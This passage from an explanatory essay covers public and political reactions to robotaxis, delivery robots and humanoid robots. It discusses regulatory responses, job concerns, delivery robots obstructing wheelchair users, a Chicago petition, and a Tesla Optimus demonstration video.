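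Public anger affects a company's permission to operate only if it reaches someone who can withdraw that permission. After KitKat's death, a San Francisco supervisor, Jackie Fielder, called for county voters to decide whether driverless cars could operate locally. But state agencies make that decision in California, so the city could do little more than ask them to act. Arizona's governor did have the power, and he suspended Uber's tests eight days after the Tempe crash. He let its competitors continue, and Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix that December.

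Political opposition also comes from concern about jobs. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers' groups had campaigned against it. About 85% of people in the analysis that KPBS describes expected driverless vehicles to lead to job losses, and a better crash record would not address that concern.

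### Delivery robots and humanoids

Evidence about robots is much weaker. Most of it is videos, petitions and local disputes, which show what people object to but not how many object.

Delivery robots mainly annoy people by being in the way, and this is worst for those who can't step around them. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described how a Starship robot had blocked the ramp she needed to get off the road as the traffic lights were about to change. The university paused the trial. In September 2025 a widely shared video showed a Serve Robotics robot colliding with a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood.

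Residents have sometimes persuaded cities to act before anyone was badly hurt. San Francisco limited delivery robots to a handful of test machines in 2017, mostly over concern about crowded pavements. In Chicago, a resident's petition in late 2025 to suspend the robots gathered more than 3,000 signatures. That is about 0.1% of the city's population, so the petition is evidence that some people feel strongly, but not of what most residents think. Starship says its robots have made more than 9 million deliveries, but people rarely post videos of the uneventful ones.

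There is even less evidence about humanoids, because hardly anyone has met one. The incidents that spread online are mostly falls and sudden movements at demonstrations. In December 2025, visitors to a Tesla event in Miami filmed an Optimus robot raising its hands to its head, as if to take off a headset, and then falling backwards. Many viewers concluded that a hidden person had been operating it. Tesla did not confirm this, but people mostly mocked the apparent concealment, much as Cruise's worst trouble came from the information it had left out. It is not known whether such videos put anyone off buying a robot. A survey of the same people before and after a humanoid first seriously injured someone in a home would be far better evidence than the videos.
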